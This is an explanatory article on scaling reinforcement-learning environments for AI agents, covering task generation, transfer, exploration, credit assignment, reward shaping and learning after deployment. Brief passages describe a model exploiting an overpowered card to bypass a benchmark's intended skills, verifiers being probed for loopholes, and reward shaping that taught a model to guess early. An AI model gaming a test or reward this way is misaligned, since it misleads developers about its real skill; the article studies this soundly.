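People cannot easily write enough tasks by hand. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* notes that a typical test of agents has between a few dozen and a few hundred tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. Models that write environments could remove this limit. *The Training Grounds* (2026), a survey of the field, cites one system, AutoEnv, that does this for an average of about $4 per environment. That is a tiny fraction of what a replica website costs, but the two kinds of environment may have little in common.

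OSWorld 2.0 reports mixed results from automating task creation. A language model quickly proposed many tasks, but the files were unrealistic, the workflows strung together unrelated steps, and the scoring often failed to allow for other valid solutions. A small group of trained people produced about 90 percent of the final tasks. Coding agents were more useful for testing the verifiers and looking for loopholes, a narrower job whose results a person could review.

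*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a more industrial approach. The developers, a team at a Shanghai company, derive tasks from existing software and files, build the workspaces that other requests need, and reconstruct reference websites. They also make new tasks by changing an existing task's request, starting state and verifier together, so that the three still match. Their broad collection of recorded attempts contains more than four million steps. When a task remains unsolved, the system saves the software's state at verified milestones so that later attempts can start from there.

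Patel expected models to build faithful copies of applications once they could program well enough, and pointed out that this would also be good programming practice. *RecreationWorld* (2026) makes this an exercise in which an agent explores a running desktop application and writes its own version. When Claude Opus 5 recreated TeXworks, an editor for typeset documents, it made 441 tool calls and wrote scripts that operated both programs and captured their screens for comparison. Opus 4.8 mostly clicked and took screenshots one at a time, and at one stage it noticed that some text it had typed had never reached the original program. An agent that missed such a slip could mistake the result of its failed test for the software's real behaviour and copy it. An agent recreating an application can check its work against the running original, but a model inventing an office workflow has no original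 to check against.

### Whether practice carries over

According to Patel, developers are mainly betting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce general skill. At $200 to $2,000 each, a million tasks would cost between $200 million and $2 billion, so the richest developers can afford to try. They hope the model will learn habits useful almost anywhere, such as recovering from mistakes and making progress on a vague assignment for weeks. It could then work in a business or an election campaign without having practised there. Supporters point to the history of language processing, where problems that had seemed to need separate research were solved with larger models and more computing power.

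Reasonable evidence suggests that practice helps a system with new tasks of a similar kind. The NorthCUA developers trained models of three sizes, first on recorded successes and then by RL, and tested them on separate sets of desktop and web tasks. Scores rose at all three sizes. The largest model, with 397 billion weights, beat two models with over a trillion weights on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original OSWorld benchmark. The team ran this evaluation itself, and the gains come from imitation and RL together. The tests also involve the same general activity as the training, so they provide little evidence about whether practice at one activity, such as using spreadsheets, helps with a very different one, such as negotiating a lease.

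In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle might prevent AI from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggested that systems might excel at everything people put into a training environment but still do less well in the real world. He thought this unlikely because RL already generalises in practice. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, agreed that this was a danger. He described a cycle in which each new model astonishes people but starts to seem stupid after about a month of use. Both men train models and their opinions are informed, but neither offered a measurement.

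The evidence on the other side is no stronger. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but do not transfer as well to other abilities. Patel cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may get worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a sign that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because handling a long text is a narrower ability than running a long project.

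The drop from 83.5 percent on the original OSWorld to 20.6 percent on its successor may not mean that skills failed to transfer, because a long task is harder even for an agent whose skill carries over perfectly. The median task in the new test is about 48 times as long. An agent that had to complete 48 short tasks in a row, with an 83.5 percent chance of success on each, would succeed about once in 6,000 attempts. This is not a prediction of the score, since real workflows contain many easier steps and allow some mistakes to be corrected, but it shows that accumulated errors alone can cause a steep drop.

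Outsiders cannot tell from rising scores on new tests whether a model has gained general skill, because developers rarely disclose everything their models have practised. A model that improves at expense claims may have become more capable in general, or its developer may have bought a few hundred environments for office work. A developer could investigate by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, except that the second copy gets no practice in one domain, such as accounting, and then testing both on accounting. If the second copy did nearly as well, the case for general skill would be much stronger. For a leading model, this would mean paying for an extra training run to produce a copy that might be worse at accounting.

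## When success is rare or comes late

Because GRPO scores each attempt against the average of its group, a model learns nothing from a task on which all its attempts fail. If one attempt in eight passes, the success has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has an advantage of −0.125. For every token the model chose, the training program then calculates

change in weights = step size × advantage × slope of ln *p*

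*p* is the probability the model gave to that token, and the slope is how much ln *p* would change if each weight rose slightly. The update therefore raises *p* when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Suppose success depended on a single choice that the model gets right 10 percent of the time, and one weight controlled the probability of that choice along the usual S-shaped curve. With a step size of 1, an update averaged over the eight attempts would raise that probability from 10 percent to 11. Training therefore needs many groups in which some attempts pass and others fail.

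If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, all eight have the same result with probability *q*⁸ + (1 − *q*)⁸. This happens about 92 percent of the time at a success rate of 1 or 99 percent, but less than 1 percent of the time at 50 percent. A task the model nearly always solves is therefore as useless as one it nearly always fails. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) left out groups with identical rewards and stopped repeating problems that the model had solved at least 90 percent of the time. Each change raised the level at which performance plateaued. But leaving out identical groups also removes the hardest tasks, where the model has most to learn.

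### Finding a first success

Suppose a task requires 20 yes-or-no choices. A model that guesses gets them all right about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). If pretraining has raised its accuracy on each choice to 90 percent, about one attempt in eight succeeds. The difficulty of finding a first success is called the exploration problem.

Pretraining does not solve it for every task. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, report that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, made 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics collection and found a correct answer to fewer than half of them. They tried adding a bonus for less predictable choices of token. The bonus made no more of the hard problems solvable, and the model's output became so random that training never recovered. (Curiosity rewards are a different approach, which pays for new experience and not for unpredictable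 wording.)

A developer can also run more attempts. At a success rate of 1 percent, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 8 percent of the time, a group of 64 about 47 percent, and a group of 512 over 99 percent. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 hours of chip time on experiments and found that the best group size grows with the available computing power and then levels off. On hard problems, bigger groups helped by finding rare successes, but groups of up to 2,048 attempts did no better than groups of 512. If the chance of success is one in a million, only about one in 2,000 groups of 512 would contain a success.

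### One result for thousands of steps

Once successes occur, training has to identify which actions caused them, which is called the credit assignment problem. In the invoicing example, the model tried two wrong ways of rounding before it found the right one. If the final version passes, GRPO reinforces the wrong edits along with the right one. If it fails because of one overlooked case, GRPO discourages all the sensible work too. Over a great many attempts, these errors tend to average out, because useful steps appear more often in the successful ones.

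An essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, *bits per sample*, divides the problem into two factors:

bits per operation = samples per operation × bits per sample

RL yields little information per operation (one arithmetic step by the computer) or per sample (one training signal). The model may have to write tens of thousands of tokens to get one reward, and a pass-or-fail reward carries a full bit only when both results are equally likely. At a success rate of 1 percent, it carries 0.08 bits on average. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that pretraining supplies roughly three bits per token. On that estimate, 10,000 tokens of pretraining text supply about 30,000 bits, while an RL attempt of the same length supplies at most one.

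*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, describes the success of RL as puzzling given such arguments. The rewards do contain very little information. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights for 200 rounds, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem. If every result was a pass or fail, the rewards contained at most 1.6 million bits, or about 200 kilobytes, yet the model became consistently better at mathematics.

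The most likely explanation is that the model could already do most of what was needed, and RL mainly changed which methods it used. For each of 240 questions, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared 16 answers from before training with 16 from after. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 percent of the later answers used a method that appeared in none of the earlier 16, although 16 samples are too few to show that the method was new to the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* also supports this explanation. It found that RL with a reward only at the end works about as well when it adjusts a very small add-on to the network as when it adjusts every weight.

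Choosing among a few existing methods takes few bits of information, while learning a new legal code would take far more. Narrowing the choice of methods can also do harm. On mathematics tests, the models trained by Cheng, Huang and colleagues usually became more accurate on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent. RL can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves, at least where success was rare but possible.

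### Starting nearer to success

In *Raising AI* (2014), Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett argued that developers should tutor learning machines as people tutor children, and listed nine ways to do it. They illustrated several with simple programs that learned to cross a grid or solve a small sliding puzzle. The programs needed less practice if they started close to the goal and then started further away as they improved, or if a tutor forced them to make the right moves. Concentrating on positions where they made mistakes also helped. The researchers did not claim that these tests showed which method was best. Developers of language models now use similar methods.

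The most common solution is demonstration. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) says that agents built for long tasks typically go through a period of imitation before RL. In work by Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026), a model with 30 billion weights learned to handle customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It averaged 59 percent on the three tests before training, 84 percent after imitation and 89 percent after RL. Most of the improvement came from demonstrations produced with the help of Claude Opus 4.5, which itself averaged 90 percent. This is an excellent result for a much cheaper model, but the method depends on having a teacher that can already do the tasks well.

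Imitation can also make a model worse. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) trained a model to copy worked solutions from another model, Gemini 3 Flash. Its single-attempt accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 51 to 10 percent, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 56 percent. A plausible reason, offered by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, is that imitation strengthens only the methods in the demonstrations, which may suit the learner badly, whereas RL strengthens any method that works and keeps more of the learner's own preferences.

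Qu and colleagues avoid this by giving the model the opening of a human or other expert solution as a hint and having it finish the problem itself. Training never requires the model to reproduce the hint, and it also practises on the same problems without one. The hints let the model succeed some of the time, and part of what it learns carries over to the problems without hints. Models trained this way solved 10 percent more of the hard training problems than models trained with standard RL, and on competition tests the method raised single-attempt accuracy from 48 to as much as 58 percent.

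A curriculum helps by starting with easier tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, generated logic puzzles whose proofs could be made as deep as they liked, and measured how many training steps a model needed to reach 90 percent accuracy. The number grew as a power of the depth:

training steps ∝ depth^γ

The order of the tasks had a large effect on γ. For puzzles whose rules use "if" and "and", the results imply these costs:

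| Training tasks | γ | Steps when depth doubles | Steps when depth rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually deeper puzzles | 1.33 | 2.5 times | 21 times |
| Even mix of depths | 1.70 | 3.2 times | 50 times |
| Only the deepest puzzles | 2.36 | 5.1 times | 229 times |

But easy tasks do not always help with hard ones. When Qu and colleagues added easier mathematics problems to a set of hard ones, the model improved quickly on the easy problems but then stalled on the hard ones, at a lower level than it reached when trained on the hard problems alone. Short proofs may help with longer ones because they are components of them, whereas two mathematics problems may have little in common. A good curriculum also moves the model on from tasks it has nearly mastered.

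Preparing graded tasks by hand is slow, so Ping and colleagues automated it. Their system extracts the rules of an environment, such as when an airline passenger may have a refund, and combines them into increasingly complicated requests. It records which rules and outcomes it has covered so that new tasks can fill the gaps. When a task or its solution fails a check, the system tries to repair it, because discarding failures would leave mostly easy tasks. With the same teacher, small student and amount of data, this method produced 71 percent success on airline tasks, compared with 59 percent for the best of three alternatives.

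Developers can also increase the permitted length of an attempt in stages. *KLong* (2026) starts with imitation and then extends the time limit during RL. *Long-MDR* (2026) uses a similar schedule for research tasks that take more than 75 rounds of tool use, because long attempts are expensive and are wasted on a model that is still poor at the work.

### Rewarding progress

Because errors accumulate, a model that completes each step correctly 90 percent of the time needs about 38,000 attempts per success on a 100-step task. Partial credit lets it learn from the failed attempts too. Fu and colleagues list the intermediate results in a reference solution and reward the model each time an attempt reaches a new one. They tested this on artificial mathematics problems of adjustable length, using a second model to judge which results each attempt had reached.

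| Reward | Shortest problems (percent solved) | Medium | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Final answer only | 68 | 8 | 9 |
| Logical correctness of each part | 33 | 8 | 8 |
| Intermediate results reached | 65 | 42 | 19 |

Partial credit did not help on the shortest problems but helped a lot on the medium-length ones. Rewarding sound logic did little on the longer problems, probably because an argument can be correct at every step without getting closer to the answer. But on real competition problems, partial credit scored about 2.5 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO on one test and lower by the same margin on the AIME.

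Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, gave agents credit for reaching milestones in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agents succeeded on 92.9 percent of long tasks, compared with 53.5 percent for GRPO, and the share of attempts that were useful for training rose from 23.7 to 82 percent. Chores divide easily into milestones, since an agent has to find a cup before it can wash it.

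Partial rewards can also distort behaviour. Bieger and colleagues give the example of a chess player who earns so many points for captures that it passes up a certain win in order to take more pieces. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without this risk:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

In this formula *s* is the state before an action and *s′* the state after it. The potential, Φ, is any score the designer assigns to states, and γ is now a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Suppose there is no discounting and an attempt passes through states with potentials of 0, 3, 1 and 4 before it ends, where the potential is 0. The extra rewards are 3, −2, 3 and −4, which add up to zero. In general, the intermediate potentials cancel and leave only Φ(end) − Φ(start). If every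 final state has a potential of zero, the extra rewards change the total by the same amount for all attempts from the same starting point, so the policy that was best before is still best. This conclusion also holds with discounting, although the arithmetic is different. A chess program rewarded in this way would gain nothing by prolonging a game to capture more pieces, because it would lose all those points at the end.

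The same cancellation makes shaping useless to a method that uses only the total reward of each attempt. Eight failures would still have equal totals, so subtracting the group average would leave nothing to learn from. Shaping has to work through the scores of individual steps. Fu and colleagues depart from the formula by letting failed attempts keep their partial credit, so the model can learn even when it never succeeds. They give an attempt that reaches the answer full credit for every intermediate result, including any it skipped, so no failure can outscore a success. The best policy is unchanged as long as some policy can reliably reach the answer, but a tight length limit can break that condition. In one experiment, a model trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens learned to guess early. When both were allowed 16,000 tokens, it did worse than a model trained with a limit of 4,000.

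When nobody can list the milestones, a second network can learn to estimate the chance of success from each intermediate state. If a step raises the estimate from 30 to 50 percent, it gets a credit of 0.2, even if a later mistake ruins the attempt. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, point out that such an estimator may predict results well overall but miss small differences between consecutive steps. Their version, which predicts eventual success explicitly, did better than other RL methods in most of their tests, by up to 4.1 percentage points. Such estimators need some successes to learn from, so they are more useful for assigning credit than for exploration.

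### What longer tasks cost

For a fixed set of tasks, the return on additional RL has become fairly predictable. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to fit curves of the form

score = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*mid ÷ *C*)^*B*)

where *R*₀ is the starting score, *A* the ceiling, *C* the computation spent and *B* the steepness of the curve. *C*mid is the amount of computation that achieves half the possible gain. With *B* equal to 2, close to the value in one of their fits, twice that amount achieves 80 percent of the gain and four times achieves 94 percent. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of their largest run closely predicted the score at 100,000 hours. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

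Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions on problems of the same kind as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also looked at other kinds. When they nearly doubled the computation, their predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning.

It is harder to determine how much more training longer tasks need. In the logic puzzles of Wang, Wang and colleagues, the exponent γ rose from 1.05 for the simplest rules to 2.60 for the richest, so doubling the depth multiplied the number of training steps by between two and six. Exponential growth, which would be much worse, fitted the data less well. But the puzzles were multiple choice with four options, so guessing succeeded a quarter of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the model almost never succeeds by chance. Accuracy also fell to the level of guessing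 on puzzles about three times as deep as those in training.

Each attempt also takes more compute. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) explains that the compute needed to generate a very long attempt grows with the square of its length, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. If doubling the depth of a task requires 2.5 times as many training steps and attempts twice as long, total compute rises about fivefold, or up to tenfold when those comparisons account for most of it. *Reasoning Cache* reduces this compute by having the model summarise its work at intervals and training it only on short pieces, each continuing from a summary.

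Long tasks therefore still require disproportionately more training, though the amount need not grow exponentially with task length if the model can start with shorter versions or receive reliable credit for partial progress. Mathematics and programming offer many opportunities for both. A business that takes five years to succeed or fail offers far fewer, and early revenue would be a poor measure of progress because a company can raise it by selling at a loss.

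## Learning after deployment

Developers normally freeze a model's weights when they release it, whereas people learn much of a job after they start it. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel repeats a common remark that new staff take six months or more to become net productive. A system meant to do such a job needs the knowledge staff gain in those months, which it could acquire in several ways, only one of which involves changing the weights.

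### An employee's first six months

A new clerk in a factory's shipping office might hear from a colleague that one customer accepts deliveries only before nine, and remember this while booking that day's lorries. A language model can do the same with information in its context, the text available to it during a session, but only until the session ends.

An AI agent can save notes in a file or database, and its harness can put the relevant ones back into the context in a later session. Anthropic's Claude remembers facts about its users in this way, according to Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn*. These notes help only if the agent wrote down the right thing, finds it again and recognizes that it applies.

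By the sixth month, the clerk can tell at a glance that an order will cause trouble, often without being able to explain why. This skill is not in her notebook. The counterpart in a neural network is a change to the weights, which affects how the network handles every later input and takes up no room in the context.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, covers notes and weights with one formula, which in words is

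(new weights, new notes) = update(old weights, old notes, experience)

With frozen weights, only the notes change.

Patel considers whether a long enough context would make changes to the weights unnecessary. If the clerk reads and hears 60,000 words a day, six months of work, or 125 days, comes to 7.5 million words, or about 10 million tokens. Transformer puts the longest contexts at one to two million tokens, so the words alone would need a context at least five times as long, and images of her screen would add a great deal more. Better hardware and designs could close that gap within a few years. Patel objects that the stored record would keep growing with every month and user, whereas people compress what they learn, which he thinks helps them apply it to new cases. The growth would raise costs, but the lack of compression is more serious, because a clerk who remembered every conversation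 would still have to work out which ones mattered to the order on her desk.

### How new training erases an old skill

The obvious way for a deployed model to learn is to change its weights, but this can damage its existing abilities. Researchers showed in 1989 that a network trained on two tasks in sequence could lose its ability to do the first while learning the second, an effect now called catastrophic forgetting.

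The shipping office provides a small example. A network has to predict how many customs forms an order needs. Its first input is 1 for every order, and its second is 1 only if the order is going abroad:

forms = *a* × (order) + *b* × (abroad)

Suppose foreign orders need four forms and domestic orders need none. Both weights start at 0, and the network first trains on foreign orders alone. Both inputs are always 1, so both weights have the same slope and rise together until each is 2 and the prediction is 4, which is correct.

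Next the network trains on domestic orders alone. The second input is now 0, so the network predicts *a*, which is 2, when the correct answer is 0. Training lowers *a* to 0 and leaves *b* at 2. When another foreign order comes in, the network predicts 0 + 2 = 2 forms, which is too few, and the shipment is held at the border.

The error in the second stage included no foreign orders, so the slope contained no information about the damage. The network was capable of both tasks, since *a* = 0 and *b* = 4 gets every order right. It can even find this answer if the training program keeps alternating between foreign and domestic orders. Another round of foreign and then domestic orders brings the weights to 0 and 3, the next brings them to 0 and 3.5, and the error on foreign orders halves each time.

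In a large model, the same weights support thousands of skills, and nobody knows in advance which ones an update will harm. Transformer describes this forgetting as sudden and complete, and mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. "Complete" is too strong for today's models, which can still write English after fine-tuning and RL. But developers choose the data for those stages carefully and test the result before release, and a model that updated itself on whatever its users were doing would have neither safeguard.

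### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for long enough can also lose much of its ability to learn new tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell two kinds of photograph apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. Accuracy on each new pair fell from 89 percent early on to 77 percent by the 2,000th pair, about the accuracy of a network with no hidden layers.

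Part of the explanation is that some of the network's units can stop learning. A typical unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If training pushes the weights to a point where the total is negative for every input, the output is always zero. Changing the weights slightly would not change the output, so the slope that training uses to adjust them is also zero, and the unit stays dead. Weights also tend to grow during training, which makes each step smaller relative to them. A new network has a variety of random units to build on, and ordinary training gradually reduces that variety.

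As a remedy, Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which keeps supplying the network with fresh units. Besides making the usual updates, the program scores each unit by multiplying the size of its output by the size of its outgoing weights. From time to time it resets a very small share of the lowest-scoring units. A reset unit gets new random incoming weights, but its outgoing weights start at zero so that the predictions do not change at once. The program then exempts the unit from resets for a while, because it would otherwise score low and be reset again before it became useful. With this addition, the network went on learning new pairs.

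The method keeps a network able to learn, but it doesn't directly protect old skills, since ordinary updates still overwrite weights. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, which introduces an interview with Richard Sutton, an RL pioneer who helped develop the method, reports his view that the same ideas make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They aim to build a system with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. The 2024 experiments used far smaller networks, so his claim still needs to be demonstrated closer to that size.

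### Ways to update a working model

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) write in *CLaaS* that an update to a deployed agent should ideally draw on the agent's accumulated experience, preserve its earlier abilities and help with future tasks. Every current method involves some trade-off in pursuing these goals.

Replay mixes old training material with the new. It is dependable, but the developer has to keep the old material and pay to train on it again. A related approach from 2016 and 2017 estimates how important each weight is to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. This avoids retraining on the old material, but makes the protected weights less available for new tasks.

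Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly. An add-on takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer, so each customer could have its own. A small add-on was enough for RL in Thinking Machines Lab's tests, but a large body of new knowledge needs a larger one. An add-on can cause forgetting while it is active, because it changes the output for every input. In *Continual learning via sparse memory finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then gave it an unrelated question-answering test. Its score fell by 89 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 71 percent with LoRA, and 11 percent when training changed only the few memory entries most specific to the new facts. Such sparse updates suit separate facts better than a skill like the clerk's, which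 affects how she reads every order.

Some methods train a model on each task separately and then combine the updates. *Agent-Dice* removes the parts of the updates that conflict and gives more weight to the parts that matter to several tasks. It reports very good results for agents that operate screens and tools. However, updates sometimes conflict because the tasks really do differ, and removing the conflict may prevent the combined model from learning that difference.

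Distillation moves knowledge from notes into a model's weights, which frees the context for other things. One copy of the model answers questions about orders with the clerk's notebook in its context. A second copy trains without the notebook until it gives nearly the same probabilities to each token. The second copy can't learn anything from the notebook that the first failed to use, and it may lose detail. Mistakes are also harder to find and correct among billions of weights than in a notebook. If the developer trains one model on many firms' notes, one customer's secrets could turn up in another's answers.

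Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, adds a layer of memory between context and weights. A small network runs beside the frozen main model and changes its own weights during use, mainly in response to surprising input. Google followed it in November 2025 with Nested Learning, in which different parts of a network update at different speeds. Layered memories need less computing power than an enormous context, but a small memory has to discard some information itself. Surprise is an imperfect guide to what is worth keeping, because a misprinted address is more surprising than a good customer's steady habits.

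### Practice at a board game

The most direct test of learning on the job is to give a system the same unfamiliar task repeatedly. Epoch AI does this with *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game. The models play the first five days of the game's story, which contain 21 objectives and take an experienced person two to four hours. They have the rulebook and may keep notes. When the context fills up, the harness replaces it with a summary (compaction), so the model retains specific lessons only if it has written them down.

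Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reported almost no learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played the game up to 30 times, knowing that only the last fifth would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert's 20 objectives. Newer models did better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

Practice did not correct two weaknesses in the models' play. The first was losing too many cards to "fatigue", which ends the day when the cards run out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight rounds. The second was that the models rarely experimented with their starting decks, although the choice of deck can double the achievable score. When Epoch AI supplied an experienced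 player's advice, scores rose by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so bad notes were not the whole problem. The models also made poor use of good ones. A more explicit guide later had a larger effect.

The results changed quickly. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's own page, describes a better measure introduced in late July:

learning score = best of the last two games out of ten − best score in a run of only two games

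Models in the two-game runs know they must score immediately. An outside audit that month found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them, and learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models two or three. Runs of 18 games added so little that Epoch AI dropped them.

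GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the staff page of one of the benchmark's designers. The best of the human players recruited that summer had used the same card. Finding it was legitimate, but it let players bypass most of the skills the game was supposed to exercise, so Epoch AI banned it. Even without the card, frontier models now average above the median human player, a large change since July. The top scores alone are not enough to tell how much of this change came from practice and how much from a stronger start.

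### Carrying experience from one job to the next

People seldom repeat an identical task at work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on series of related tasks in six fields, including software, sales forecasting and poker. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar shop database that has cryptic table names and lists prices in cents for some goods and dollars for others. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

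The benchmark runs each system twice, once with its memory intact and once with a fresh start for every question:

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.2 out of 1 without memory and 0.4 with it has a gain of 25 percent, which is about what the best system achieved. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, a leaderboard from one of the benchmark's developers, later gave slightly different figures for the same twelve systems.

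| Model | Memory | Gain, June paper (percent) | Gain, later leaderboard (percent) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4 | 24.1 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which compacts old context | 23.9 | 24.1 | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 | 18.2 | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1 | 18.9 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | 20.2 | 22.4 | $18 |
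| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 | 15.6 | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6 | 7.7 | $63 |

In tests by Asawa and colleagues, elaborate memory systems had no reliable advantage over simply keeping the whole history. The paper concludes that the full history works better, but Mem0 did as well with the same model, and the margins of error run to several points. ACE cost over three times as much as plain history for less than half the gain. The agents often clung to mistaken early conclusions despite feedback that their answers were wrong. With GPT-5.4, the full history gave almost no benefit on the first question after a change in the task, so the model was adapting to each new situation but carried little over from earlier ones. None of the twelve systems updates its weights or uses a model from the second half of 2026.

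The choice of tasks strongly affects such results. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sequences of tasks with sequences built so that earlier solutions, evidence or procedures could be reused later. Good memory designs hardly outperformed bad ones on the ordinary sequences but did on the reusable ones, at least in how well an agent learned new things. On ordinary sequences and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse. A benchmark built from reusable parts therefore measures how well a memory system works when there is something to reuse, and may overstate how well it would work in a real office. *ContinualSkillBench* found that working through tasks in order usually helped, but how much it helped varied widely between models and fields.

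The *Continual Learning Exam* is closer to a clerk's career. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments in the same professional role, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3 percent of tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. An agent could get similar results without learning anything. With a constant 75 percent chance of passing each assignment, it would pass 46 percent of them and finish 24 percent of the tasks. Later assignments may be harder, so a constant pass rate could conceal some learning. Checking this would require a comparison with an agent that starts afresh on each assignment.

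Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested five agents on a series of machine-learning research problems, with and without the files and conversation from earlier problems. The agents had 30 minutes for each problem. A quarter of the way through, those with experience led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower with experience than without it. Most of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. The pattern is plausible, though, because experience probably mainly saves a capable agent time, and 30 minutes was evidently enough for the agents without it to catch up.

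### A bottleneck or an inconvenience?

In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him later that year. Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas went further and predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer.

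By the autumn of 2026, learning after deployment had not been solved well enough to satisfy an employer. Agents were getting better at using notes, as the board game shows, but gains from experience were modest and unreliable on most other tests, and the models' weights stayed frozen. Douglas gave no measurable criterion, so he could count the notes as success. Amodei's milder claim has held up better. In July the frontier models did not improve with practice at the game, but within about three months several of them did, without any publicly known breakthrough in updating weights.

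Some observers consider the problem less important than Patel does. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special solution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models could transform the world even if they never learned continually. There is good evidence that models can learn quickly within a session. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with people on unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. Once the model had worked out the rules, it generally needed about as many actions as a person. The comparison covers only levels that Astra completed, and the games are much shorter than six months of office work.

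Patel's strongest point is that almost none of the computing power spent on serving users improves the model. He estimates that this is 30 to 50 percent of an AI laboratory's total, and it is spent where models work in real organisations and make real mistakes. Good notes could preserve some of the lessons for one customer, but they would not give the next model the judgement it could gain from work in a thousand different offices.

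Sutton and Javed make a more basic argument, which they call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep updating its approximations. This applies even if the world doesn't change, because an agent with limited capacity does best to use it on the part of the world it is dealing with now, and that part changes as the agent moves from one job to another. They also consider synthetic data a big mistake, since whatever produces it is smaller than the world too.

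The premise is hard to dispute, and it implies that no model can know everything it will need on the day of its release. But it does not show that a model must learn continuously or by updating its weights. For clerical work, an employer might be content with a model that kept good notes and received new weights every few months, provided that nothing important changed in between and the notes could hold what mattered. The hypothesis poses a greater problem for AI systems in work where neither condition holds, such as running a business through a crisis that nobody has written about.

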